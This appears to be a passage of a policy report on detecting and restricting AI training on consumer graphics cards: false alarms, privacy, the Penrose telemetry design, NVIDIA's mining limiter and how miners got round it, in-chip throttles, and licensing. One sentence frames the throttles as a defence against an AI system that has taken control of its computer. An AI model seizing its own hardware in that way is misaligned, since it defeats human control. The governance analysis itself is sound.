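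A single game could also cause false alarms in many homes at once, because many people play the same games. If a new release looked like training and 5% of the 10 million cards ran it, the detector could flag half a million people in the game's first week. The operator would easily notice an error on that scale and could correct it by adding recordings of the game to the classifier's data. People who use rare programs might wait much longer for a correction. Tracing a false alarm to a program would require knowing what the flagged computers were running, which is more intrusive than collecting power readings.

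### Setting the threshold

The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for the classifier's score s, its estimated probability that the card is training. But Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other work equal weight when they fitted the classifier, so its scores assume that half of all windows are training. If the true share is p, the odds become

[s / (1 − s)] × [p / (1 − p)].

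If 1% of windows contain training, a window that scores 0.9 has only an 8% chance of being one of them, and a window that scores 0.99 has a 50% chance. If 0.1% contain training, the chance at a score of 0.99 is just 9%. A home monitor would therefore need a threshold very close to 1, and 1,404 test runs are too few to establish how reliable the scores are in that range.

A stricter threshold also misses more training, and LoRA runs would probably be among the first missed because their pattern is weaker. A rule that waits longer misses short runs. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, report that someone can make a LoRA adapter, a small file that customises an image model, with as few as 20 pictures, 24 GB of graphics memory and about 15 minutes. A rule that required half an hour of steady flags would miss every such run and many longer ones. With a 98.9% detection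 rate and independent errors, the chance that 60 windows in a row all produce a flag is only 52%. Requiring flags in most windows instead of all of them would solve the problem for longer runs, but the rule would still miss the short ones.

How much false alarms matter depends on the rule being enforced. A regulator enforcing a limit of 10^22 FLOP could collect weeks of evidence before flagging a card, because one RTX 5090 would need about four years to reach that limit. Someone looking for dangerous fine-tuning would have to decide within minutes and accept many more false alarms.

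### Lawful training on personal devices

Even a correct flag would rarely be evidence of wrongdoing. No law in force appears to restrict training on personal computers as such, and people do it for many ordinary reasons. (Some graphics software even trains a small network while someone plays a game.)

Students and researchers are one large group that could set off false alarms. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, says researchers often fine-tune smaller models on individual computers, and it lists the RTX 4090 among the cards in university labs. Many have little choice, since *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 85% of academic AI researchers had no budget for cloud computing. In a survey by DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data,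 24% of respondents had their own GPUs for training or running language models, though some of these GPUs probably belonged to employers.

Hobbyists make many image adapters. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 221,304 adapters on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, in January 2025. About half of the site's models had the tag "character" and a third had the tag "anime". The number of home training runs could be lower or higher than this count, since people train some adapters on rented machines and never publish others.

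Some of this is harmful. About 15% of the adapters imitate real people, according to Wagner and Cetinic. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 such models, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads. They examined 2,000 of them closely and found that 96% depicted women, with no sign that the women had agreed. Many were meant for making sexual images, which the hosting sites forbid and some countries' laws restrict.

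An adapter's finished file can reveal whether it imitates a real person or a painting style, which power and memory readings can't. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to find adapters made for child sexual abuse images without generating any pictures. It uses a harmless substitute, 300 adapters trained on faces of different ages. From the weights alone, a classifier distinguished children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same features predicted the optimizer, the learning rate and the size of the added matrices no better than chance. A hosting site could run this check on every upload without monitoring anyone's computer, but it would miss adapters that people keep to themselves.

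Some devices train models as part of a normal feature, so a detector could correctly flag training during ordinary use. Apple introduced Personal Voice in 2023 for people at risk of losing their speech, for example from the nerve disease ALS. The user records 150 sentences, and overnight the iPhone, iPad or Mac fine-tunes two models to produce a synthetic version of the user's voice. It adjusts every parameter in one of the two models.

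Phones also train models together through federated learning, in which each phone computes an update from its own data and sends only the update to a server. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had trained more than 30 models this way for Gboard, its phone keyboard. For the Brazilian Portuguese model, at least 12,000 phones took part in each of 2,000 rounds over 14 days. No phone could take part more than twice, so the run must have involved at least 12 million phones. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025) describes the same approach for a model that predicts which app someone will open.

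Google has since moved much of this work off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares an older run for the Japanese keyboard with a new system. In the older run, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones did some training over 38 days. In the new system, phones upload encrypted data and protected servers do the training. A perfect detector of training would have flagged all 8.5 million phones in the older run, but it would flag no phones under the new system, which serves the same purpose.

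These phones don't have NVIDIA graphics cards, so the error rates in the table don't apply to them. But the phones show that the share of devices doing lawful training can be far above 1%, and that one company's engineering decision can change that share within months.

### What the readings reveal about a person

Rahman and Tajdari's nine signals include no code or data, which addresses the concerns of a cloud customer with trade secrets to protect. At home, the hours when someone uses the computer are private too.

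Reading nine signals once a second produces 777,600 numbers per card per day, and a small share of them can reveal personal information. The RTX 5080 desktop in Rahman and Tajdari's study drew 48 watts at the wall when idle, and a demanding game can raise that by hundreds of watts. A few weeks of power readings would show when the owner usually gets home, how late they stay up and when they go on holiday. An employer with access to the record could see that an employee had probably spent a work morning playing a game.

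The monitor could run the classifier on the owner's computer and send only the verdicts, which would keep most of this private. But an owner who wanted to challenge a false flag would need the readings behind it, so the computer would have to store them for a while. If the owner can't be trusted to report training, the monitor would also have to send regular messages to prove that it was still working, and those messages would show when the computer was on.

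### Penrose

*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed design for collecting GPU measurements from many users without learning what any one of them is doing. The team, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and NVIDIA, wants to show chip designers how people use their products, not to detect training.

Penrose collects data from volunteers in four steps:

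1. **Identify the program.** The software on the user's computer records the sequence of kernels that the GPU runs. It turns each sequence of 10,000 kernels into a scrambled fingerprint, so that a server can recognise the same application on different computers without receiving its name.
2. **Take samples.** For one kernel in every 10,000, it reads performance counters, such as how busy the matrix units and memory are.
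3. **Summarise.** After 10,000 samples from one application, it sorts the values into a histogram with 128 bins and discards their order.
4. **Encrypt and send.** It encrypts the histogram and sends it through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address, using a new route each time.

The encryption lets a server add up numbers that it can't read. Multiplying two encrypted values gives the encrypted sum:

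Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a + b).

An independent organisation runs this server and adds together histograms from many users. The chip designer holds the only key and receives only the totals. The protection depends on the two organisations following the rules and not working together.

Penrose slows applications very little because it samples sparsely. It slowed 154 AI applications by 0.045% on average, although the worst case, a short job, slowed by 7%. Sampling one kernel in 1,000 raised the average slowdown to 7.55%. These measurements used Nsight Compute, which is far slower when it examines every kernel. The fingerprints identified the right application more than 95% of the time.

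The cost of monitoring is also low. A server for 100,000 GPUs costs about $5,500 a year, or 6 cents per GPU, so monitoring 10 million cards would cost about $550,000 a year. But McDougall and colleagues tested the design on only 32 A100s and simulated larger numbers of GPUs. All the applications they used were AI programs, so it isn't clear how well the fingerprints would work for games.

Penrose couldn't determine whether a particular machine was training a model. The server can't link two submissions from the same user, and nobody can decrypt a single user's histogram as long as the two organisations keep their data apart. McDougall and colleagues also removed the order of events from the histograms, because the timing of activity could help to identify a user. This loses the repeating cycle of a training step. With kernels of average length, a histogram takes about 50 minutes to fill,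 so a 15-minute run would supply less than a third of one and might not appear at all.

Someone could adapt the fingerprints for enforcement by comparing them with those of known training programs. A match would probably be stronger evidence than power readings, but the operator would have to remove the anonymity and would then learn which recognised programs each person ran. Users could also submit false data. McDougall and colleagues suggest the chip could sign its readings, a feature they find in data-centre chips such as the H100.

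Even without such changes, Penrose could help estimate how common training is on home computers, the number missing from the table of false alarms. Anyone can run a public training program and compute its fingerprint, and the server counts how often it receives each fingerprint. The estimate would cover only volunteers, who are unlikely to include people training models in secret.

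## What a detector could trigger: reports, slowdowns and restricted chips

Once a detector has flagged a graphics card, software can warn the owner, report the card to someone else, slow the card down or stop the program running on it. A manufacturer could also sell gaming cards that train models poorly, which would not require detection. The closest precedent is NVIDIA's attempt in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards.

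### Four responses

A slowdown that removes a share c of a card's speed stretches a job of length t to

t / (1 − c).

The table applies this to the earlier example of a 67-minute LoRA run on an RTX 5090 and to a game running at 60 frames a second, on the assumption that a slowdown affects both equally.

| Response | The fine-tuning run | A game flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the owner | Continues | The player sees a message |
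| Report the card | Continues, but someone else learns of it | Someone may investigate the player |
| Halve the speed | Takes 2 hours 14 minutes | 30 frames a second |
| Cut the speed by 80% | Takes 5 hours 35 minutes | 12 frames a second |
| Stop the program | Ends | The game closes |

A mistaken warning does little harm, but an owner who has just started a training run learns nothing from a correct one. Warnings are more useful when someone other than the owner is using the computer, such as an intruder who has installed hidden software or a student on a school's machine.

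People would have to follow up on the reports. In the earlier example of 10 million cards, of which 1% were training, a single round of verdicts produced about 400,000 flags. Spending 15 minutes on each would take about 100,000 hours, a year's work for more than 50 people. Three quarters of the flags would be wrong, and most of the rest would probably be for lawful training.

An automatic slowdown needs no investigators, but it penalises the owner before anyone has checked the flag. If a card cut its speed by 80% for half a minute after each of the 11 or so false flags in a three-hour gaming session, the game would repeatedly become almost unplayable.

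A slowdown hinders large runs more than small ones. A developer who needed 1,600 gaming cards to reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would need 8,000 if each card lost 80% of its speed, but the owner of a single card could still finish the LoRA run overnight. Slowing cards down could therefore help enforce a limit on training compute, but enforcing a ban on particular kinds of fine-tuning would require blocking. Doctorow's objection to computers that block programs applies most directly to that response.

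### NVIDIA's mining limiter

In early 2021, graphics cards were scarce, and gamers were competing for them with people who mined Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network paid miners for solving puzzles with their computers. In February, NVIDIA announced that its new mid-range card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at half its normal hash rate, the number of puzzle attempts per second. The driver slowed the card when it detected specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm.

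The limit applied only to the new card. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*, older cards of the same generation kept their full mining speed even with the new driver. PC Gamer thought this was fair because mining was legal and some people had bought their cards for it, and suggested that slowing those cards might have had legal consequences. A manufacturer that wanted to restrict training would face the same problem with every consumer card it had already sold.

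NVIDIA also announced a separate line of mining cards with no video outputs and with lower clock speeds and voltages, which made them more efficient at mining. People who train models at home have no comparable alternative, because NVIDIA's products for AI are its data-centre chips, and an H100 costs about 15 times as much as an RTX 4090. A limiter on training would leave many students and hobbyists able to afford only rented computers.

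The limiter's first weakness was its narrow focus on Ethereum. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported tests by a YouTuber who had obtained a card before its release. The card mined several other currencies at full speed, and two of them each brought in about $6.50 a day. At that rate, it would have earned back its $329 list price in less than two months, although Tom's Hardware expected shops to charge much more. The limiter still made the card less attractive to miners, because other currencies were generally less profitable than Ethereum, but miners still had a reason to buy one.

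NVIDIA itself caused the next failure in March 2021, when it gave developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme a new driver without the complete limiter. Two German technology sites found that the card could mine Ethereum at full speed with this driver. NVIDIA said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. But *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that people already had copies and the driver had no expiry date.

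The RTX 3060 accepted only drivers that NVIDIA had signed, which was meant to stop miners from substituting an altered one. This driver lacked the limiter but had a genuine signature, so the card accepted it. Every earlier driver for the card had included the limiter, so miners couldn't avoid it by installing an old version.

The damage was only partial, because the driver was for Windows and large mining operations mostly used Linux. Smith also notes that some of the limiter's other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer. The limiter evidently checked how the computer was set up as well as what the card was calculating. A training detector could use similar clues, but a computer used for occasional fine-tuning may be set up exactly like one used only for games.

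NVIDIA later put limiters on new versions of other cards in the same series. Miners and software developers found ways around them, and by May 2022 publicly available mining software could restore full speed. In September 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with another way of securing its network, which left no Ethereum mining for the limiter to detect. The limiter had lasted about a year and a half. It may have given NVIDIA some time, but it is hard to say how many more cards reached gamers as a result.

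AMD, the other main maker of gaming cards at the time, said in March 2021 that it would not block any workload on its cards, including mining. It argued that their design already favoured games, because they had a large cache and a fairly narrow connection to memory, while mining benefits from a wide one. A limiter on one company's cards can therefore send buyers to a competitor, unless the law imposes the same restriction on both companies.

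### Detecting mining for the owner

Other mining detectors protect the computer's owner. Criminals often install hidden mining software on other people's computers, where it uses the victim's electricity and slows everything else down. In April 2021, Microsoft added Intel's Threat Detection Technology to Defender for Endpoint, its security software for organisations. Intel's technology uses a machine-learning classifier to recognise the pattern of mining in the main processor's performance counters. It then alerts Defender, which can stop the program.

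This works even if the miner's files look harmless, because the software still has to do the calculations. Academic researchers have used the same idea to find mining in web browsers, on cloud servers and on graphics cards. A miner repeats a short calculation for hours, which leaves a very regular pattern in the counters for their detectors to find.

The owner of an infected computer has no reason to falsify the counters or install an altered driver. The same would be true of someone whose computer was secretly used for training, so a detector in ordinary security software could be useful there without the tamper-resistant readings that a regulator would need. A regulator looking for forbidden training at home would have to enforce its rules against the hardware's owners, as NVIDIA did with its limiter.

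### Why training is a harder target

Everyone who mined Ethereum had to use the same algorithm, because the network rejected answers produced any other way. Each attempt read 64 blocks of 128 bytes, scattered across a dataset of more than 4 GB. That is 8,192 bytes per attempt, so a card with a memory bandwidth of W bytes per second could make at most

W / 8,192

attempts per second. The RTX 3060 moves 360 billion bytes a second, which allows about 44 million attempts. A miner could write the program differently, but couldn't avoid those reads. Ordinary software has little reason to read memory in this way, so a detector that looks for this pattern should cause few false alarms.

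No network checks how someone trains a model. The developer chooses the model's size, the number format, the optimizer and the amount of text in each batch, and many combinations produce a useful result. The definition covers everything from a full run on several cards to LoRA and the tiny lighting network that trains while someone plays a game. Training also shares its forward pass with inference.

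A limiter for all mining would have had similar difficulties. Tom's Hardware asked why NVIDIA hadn't slowed every kind of mining, and pointed out that machine learning, cryptography and some graphics work can look like mining to a detector. A broader limiter might therefore have affected AI users by mistake. A detector for one training program would be much easier to build than one for all training, but people could switch to another program, as miners could switch to another currency.

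Halving the speed also affects miners and AI developers differently. A miner earns money for each attempt, so halving the attempts cuts income by about half for as long as the limiter works. Someone who trains a model at half speed gets the same model in twice the time. The delay matters a great deal to a company racing competitors, but much less to someone adapting a model at home.

### The RTX 5090D

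The RTX 5090D is a version of the RTX 5090 that NVIDIA made for China to comply with US export rules. Shortly before its launch in January 2025, a user of Chiphell, a Chinese hardware forum, claimed that the card would restrict itself after three seconds of certain kinds of work, including AI and mining. Such a lock would be closer to a training limiter than anything NVIDIA had announced.

Two outlets reported the claim with different details. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* says the lock limits the card's power, and therefore its speed, when someone uses several graphics cards together, mines cryptocurrency or runs AI tasks. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* reports that AI inference and mining trigger it, but that generative AI is apparently unaffected. Those last two details are hard to reconcile,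 since generative AI produces text and images by inference. Both articles relied on the same forum user and appeared before anyone could test a finished card, so they are weak evidence that the lock exists.

Three seconds would also be little time for a reliable decision. The shortest window that Rahman and Tajdari tested was five seconds. A driver has more information than the NVML readings they used, but it would have to distinguish a chatbot from the neural networks inside games, such as those in NVIDIA's DLSS graphics features, which HotHardware expected the card not to restrict.

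The reduction in the card's official AI speed is much better documented. NVIDIA's product page lists 2,375 AI TOPS (trillion operations per second) for the RTX 5090D and 3,352 for the ordinary RTX 5090, a cut of 29%. The two cards have the same number of general-purpose cores, the same clock speeds and the same 32 GB of memory. Tom's Hardware could not establish how NVIDIA lowered the AI figure. NVIDIA had cut back its previous card for China, the RTX 4090D, by removing 12.8% of the general-purpose cores, which affects games as well as AI.

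The export rules probably explain the number. They score a chip by its total processing performance,

TPP = T × b,

where T is its speed in trillion operations per second and b is the number of bits in each value. The rules use the combination that gives the highest score, and 4,800 is an important threshold. NVIDIA's AI TOPS figures count 4-bit operations and include a doubling for skipping zeros, which the rules ignore. The RTX 5090 therefore scores 3,352 / 2 × 4 = 6,704, while the RTX 5090D scores 4,750, just below the threshold.

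This kind of cut needs no detector and creates no false alarms, but its effect is limited. If 16-bit training slowed by the same 29%, the 67-minute LoRA run would take about 95 minutes. A conversation with a model would probably slow less, because the speed of text generation depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

### Throttles inside the chip

NVIDIA's limiter depended on its driver, and a faulty driver disabled most of it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes building a limiter into the chip itself, with no interface that software could use to change it. The design is mainly intended for cases where an AI system has gained control of the computer it runs on, but it also covers human misuse.

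They looked for ways to slow AI without disabling the whole chip, and simulated an A100, a data-centre chip, while it ran parts of several language models. Most of their throttles act on the L2 cache, a store on the chip that all its cores share and that holds recently used data. Another acts on shared memory, a smaller and faster store within each core. They reduced each resource to an eighth of its normal level, or in the case of latency made each access take eight times as long:

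| What the throttle restricts | Speed lost when reading prompts | Speed lost when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% |
| L2 cache latency | 3% | 80% |
| Clock of the chip's internal network | 87% | 59% |

Reading a prompt involves large multiplications that use the same data repeatedly. With a smaller cache, the chip has to fetch that data from main graphics memory more often. Text generation does little calculation with each weight, so it gains little from a large cache, but it slows down when every memory request takes longer.

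A smaller cache would probably slow training too, because the main multiplications in training resemble those in prompt reading, though Ma and Forzani did not simulate training. If so, a throttle on cache size could slow training severely while barely affecting how fast a chatbot writes answers. The chatbot would still take longer to read long documents. In the simulations, the cache-size throttle worked well on large batches and the latency throttle on small ones, with the changeover between 512 and 1,024 tokens processed at once. A throttle for training would have to cover both ranges.

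The throttles would be cheap to build, because processors already contain similar circuits for other purposes. Restricting the cache means marking some of its sections as closed to new data. The chip needs a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, for each section at each level of restriction:

16 sections × 8 levels × 40 cache banks = 5,120 flip-flops.

The latency throttle needs 10,680 transistors, still a negligible number on a chip with 54 billion. The throttles that slow prompt reading took full effect within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. At the A100's speed of 1.41 billion cycles a second, the longest of these delays is 57 microseconds, not the 50 milliseconds that Ma and Forzani give.

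They also tested throttles in pairs. Two throttles that each halve the speed would leave a quarter of it if they acted independently. Most pairs slowed the chip less than independent throttles would, because both restricted the same part of the work. Some pairs slowed it more. For example, a smaller cache forces the chip to use its main memory more, so slowing that memory as well has a larger effect.

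To estimate the effect on other users, Ma and Forzani ran six sample programs from scientific computing, graphics and data conversion. The three cache throttles slowed all six much less than they slowed the language models. The throttle on shared memory was nearly as selective, but it strongly affected a program that simulates waves. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed almost every program.

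None of the six samples was a complete game. Recent gaming cards have much larger caches than older ones, partly because games benefit from them, so a cache throttle might lower the frame rate more than these samples suggest. The throttle doesn't affect a player until something triggers it, so its effect on games depends on the detector's false alarms as well as on the slowdown.

Ma and Forzani do not design a detector. A classifier built into the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority could trigger the throttle. If home computers relied on signed messages, somebody would hold a key that could slow millions of people's graphics cards. A thief could misuse the key, and a government could demand it for another purpose. The protection also covers only the throttle itself. If triggering it depended on readings from software that the owner controls, the owner could prevent that without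 tampering with the throttle.

### Gaming chips that are poor at AI

Manufacturers could do without a detector by designing gaming chips that are always slow at AI. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) argue that policymakers can specify such chips by limiting particular design features. Such limits could help provide the technical definition of a gaming card that IAPS had found missing, one that designers couldn't work around.

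Ning and Wentzlaff's results show why theoretical speed is a poor basis for a rule. They searched for chip designs that complied with US export limits and ran language models as fast as possible. Compared with an existing restricted chip, the best designs read prompts 4% faster and generated text 27% faster. The limits restricted calculation much more effectively than text generation. Adding limits on the chip's architecture to the existing measures made its performance on a given task much more predictable, with a range of possible results up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical speed alone.

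Their work concerns inference, so it doesn't show how well such a chip would resist training. A few calculations with existing gaming cards suggest the effect on small runs would be modest.

The most obvious feature to remove is the matrix units. Without them, an RTX 5090 could still train on its general-purpose units, which can do 104.8 trillion operations a second, half the matrix units' rate in 16-bit training. At the same efficiency, the LoRA run would take a little over two hours instead of 67 minutes. Games would lose much more, because DLSS relies on the matrix units. A designer could instead keep the matrix units fast in the low-precision formats that suit DLSS and make them slow in the formats that training needs. That would protect games, but it would stop working if someone found a good way to train in the low-precision formats. Researchers are trying to find one because it would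 make all training cheaper.

Limiting a graphics card's memory would make larger models harder to train. A 16 GB limit would block LoRA training of the 8-billion-parameter example, which takes about 25 GB, but not QLoRA, which needs about 13 GB for the same run. An 8 GB limit would block the QLoRA run too, unless the program kept part of the model in the computer's main memory. People could still fine-tune smaller models, as Avinash did with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an 8 GB card. Many recent games need more than 8 GB at high settings, so a limit this low would affect players more than people who train small models. It would also prevent many owners from running a capable chatbot privately on their own computers.

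AMD's account of its 2021 cards suggests a less damaging approach, which is to pair a large cache with less memory bandwidth. Games would still run well because they reuse much of the same data from one frame to the next. Mining gains little from the cache because it reads scattered data. Training would be harder to slow this way, since matrix multiplication also uses the cache well, as Ma and Forzani's simulations show. Low bandwidth would slow the optimizer update, but that update takes a tiny share of the time in a LoRA run. The design would also slow text generation considerably, so it might hurt people who run models at home more than people who train them.

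A restricted design applies the same limits to everyone who buys the card, including people who would never train a model. But it doesn't require monitoring the owner, and there is no detector that could mistake a game for training. The restriction would take years to have much effect, because existing cards would keep their full speed.

### Licences and fixed groups of chips

Another way to avoid classifying programs is to limit how much a card can do without permission. CNAS describes an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A security module on the chip would check the key and stop the chip from working if the key had expired. CNAS suggests refusing renewal when someone obtained a chip in breach of export rules or won't take part in a legally required check. The module could also require current firmware, which would force owners to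 install security fixes. Some commercial hardware already uses such licences, and a firmware update could add an early version to exported AI chips.

Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND proposed a version called offline licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024). Each licence would unlock a certain amount of computing, after which the owner would need another. The owner could load the licence by hand, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. Like CNAS, Kulp and colleagues designed this for data-centre chips under export control, not for gaming cards.

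An allowance of this kind couldn't distinguish fine-tuning from gaming. Suppose a game uses 40% of the RTX 5090's general-purpose speed for three hours a day. That comes to

0.4 × (104.8 × 10^12) × 10,800 ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP

a day, more than the 3.2 × 10^17 of the whole LoRA run. Over a year, the player would use about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. A card that trained day and night at 80 trillion FLOP a second would use about 15 times as much. An annual allowance of 5 × 10^20 FLOP would therefore leave the player plenty of room and stop the constantly training card after about 72 days, but it would also permit more than 1,500 LoRA runs. Someone who rendered films or donated computing time to medical research could exhaust the allowance without training anything.

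Counting only operations on the matrix units would separate games from training more clearly, at least for games that use little AI. People who run chatbots or generate images at home would still use up their allowance. Every owner would also depend on whoever issued the licences. If the manufacturer went bankrupt or stopped supporting an old card, the card would become useless when its last licence ran out.

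Kulp and colleagues' other proposal, the fixed set, would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. Ansari points out that export controls rest on the assumption that buyers can't combine many weaker chips to match a few powerful ones, but the controls themselves don't prevent this. The fixed set addresses that weakness. A data-centre chip in a small set could still do useful work, but combining many such sets into a large cluster would be much harder.

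A fixed set would have less to restrict on gaming cards, because it would have to limit traffic over PCIe, which every game uses to load data. In the earlier example of training across many homes, each computer uploaded less than 5 Mbit/s on average. A game can move thousands of times as much data per second between the card and the rest of the computer, so no limit that allowed normal play would stop that kind of training.

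The driver could instead refuse to use several cards for one job, as the forum user claimed the RTX 5090D does. HotHardware notes that gamers largely gave up using several cards long ago, so most wouldn't notice. The restriction would mainly affect 3D artists who render on several cards and university groups that can't afford data-centre chips. It wouldn't stop someone from fine-tuning a model on a single card.
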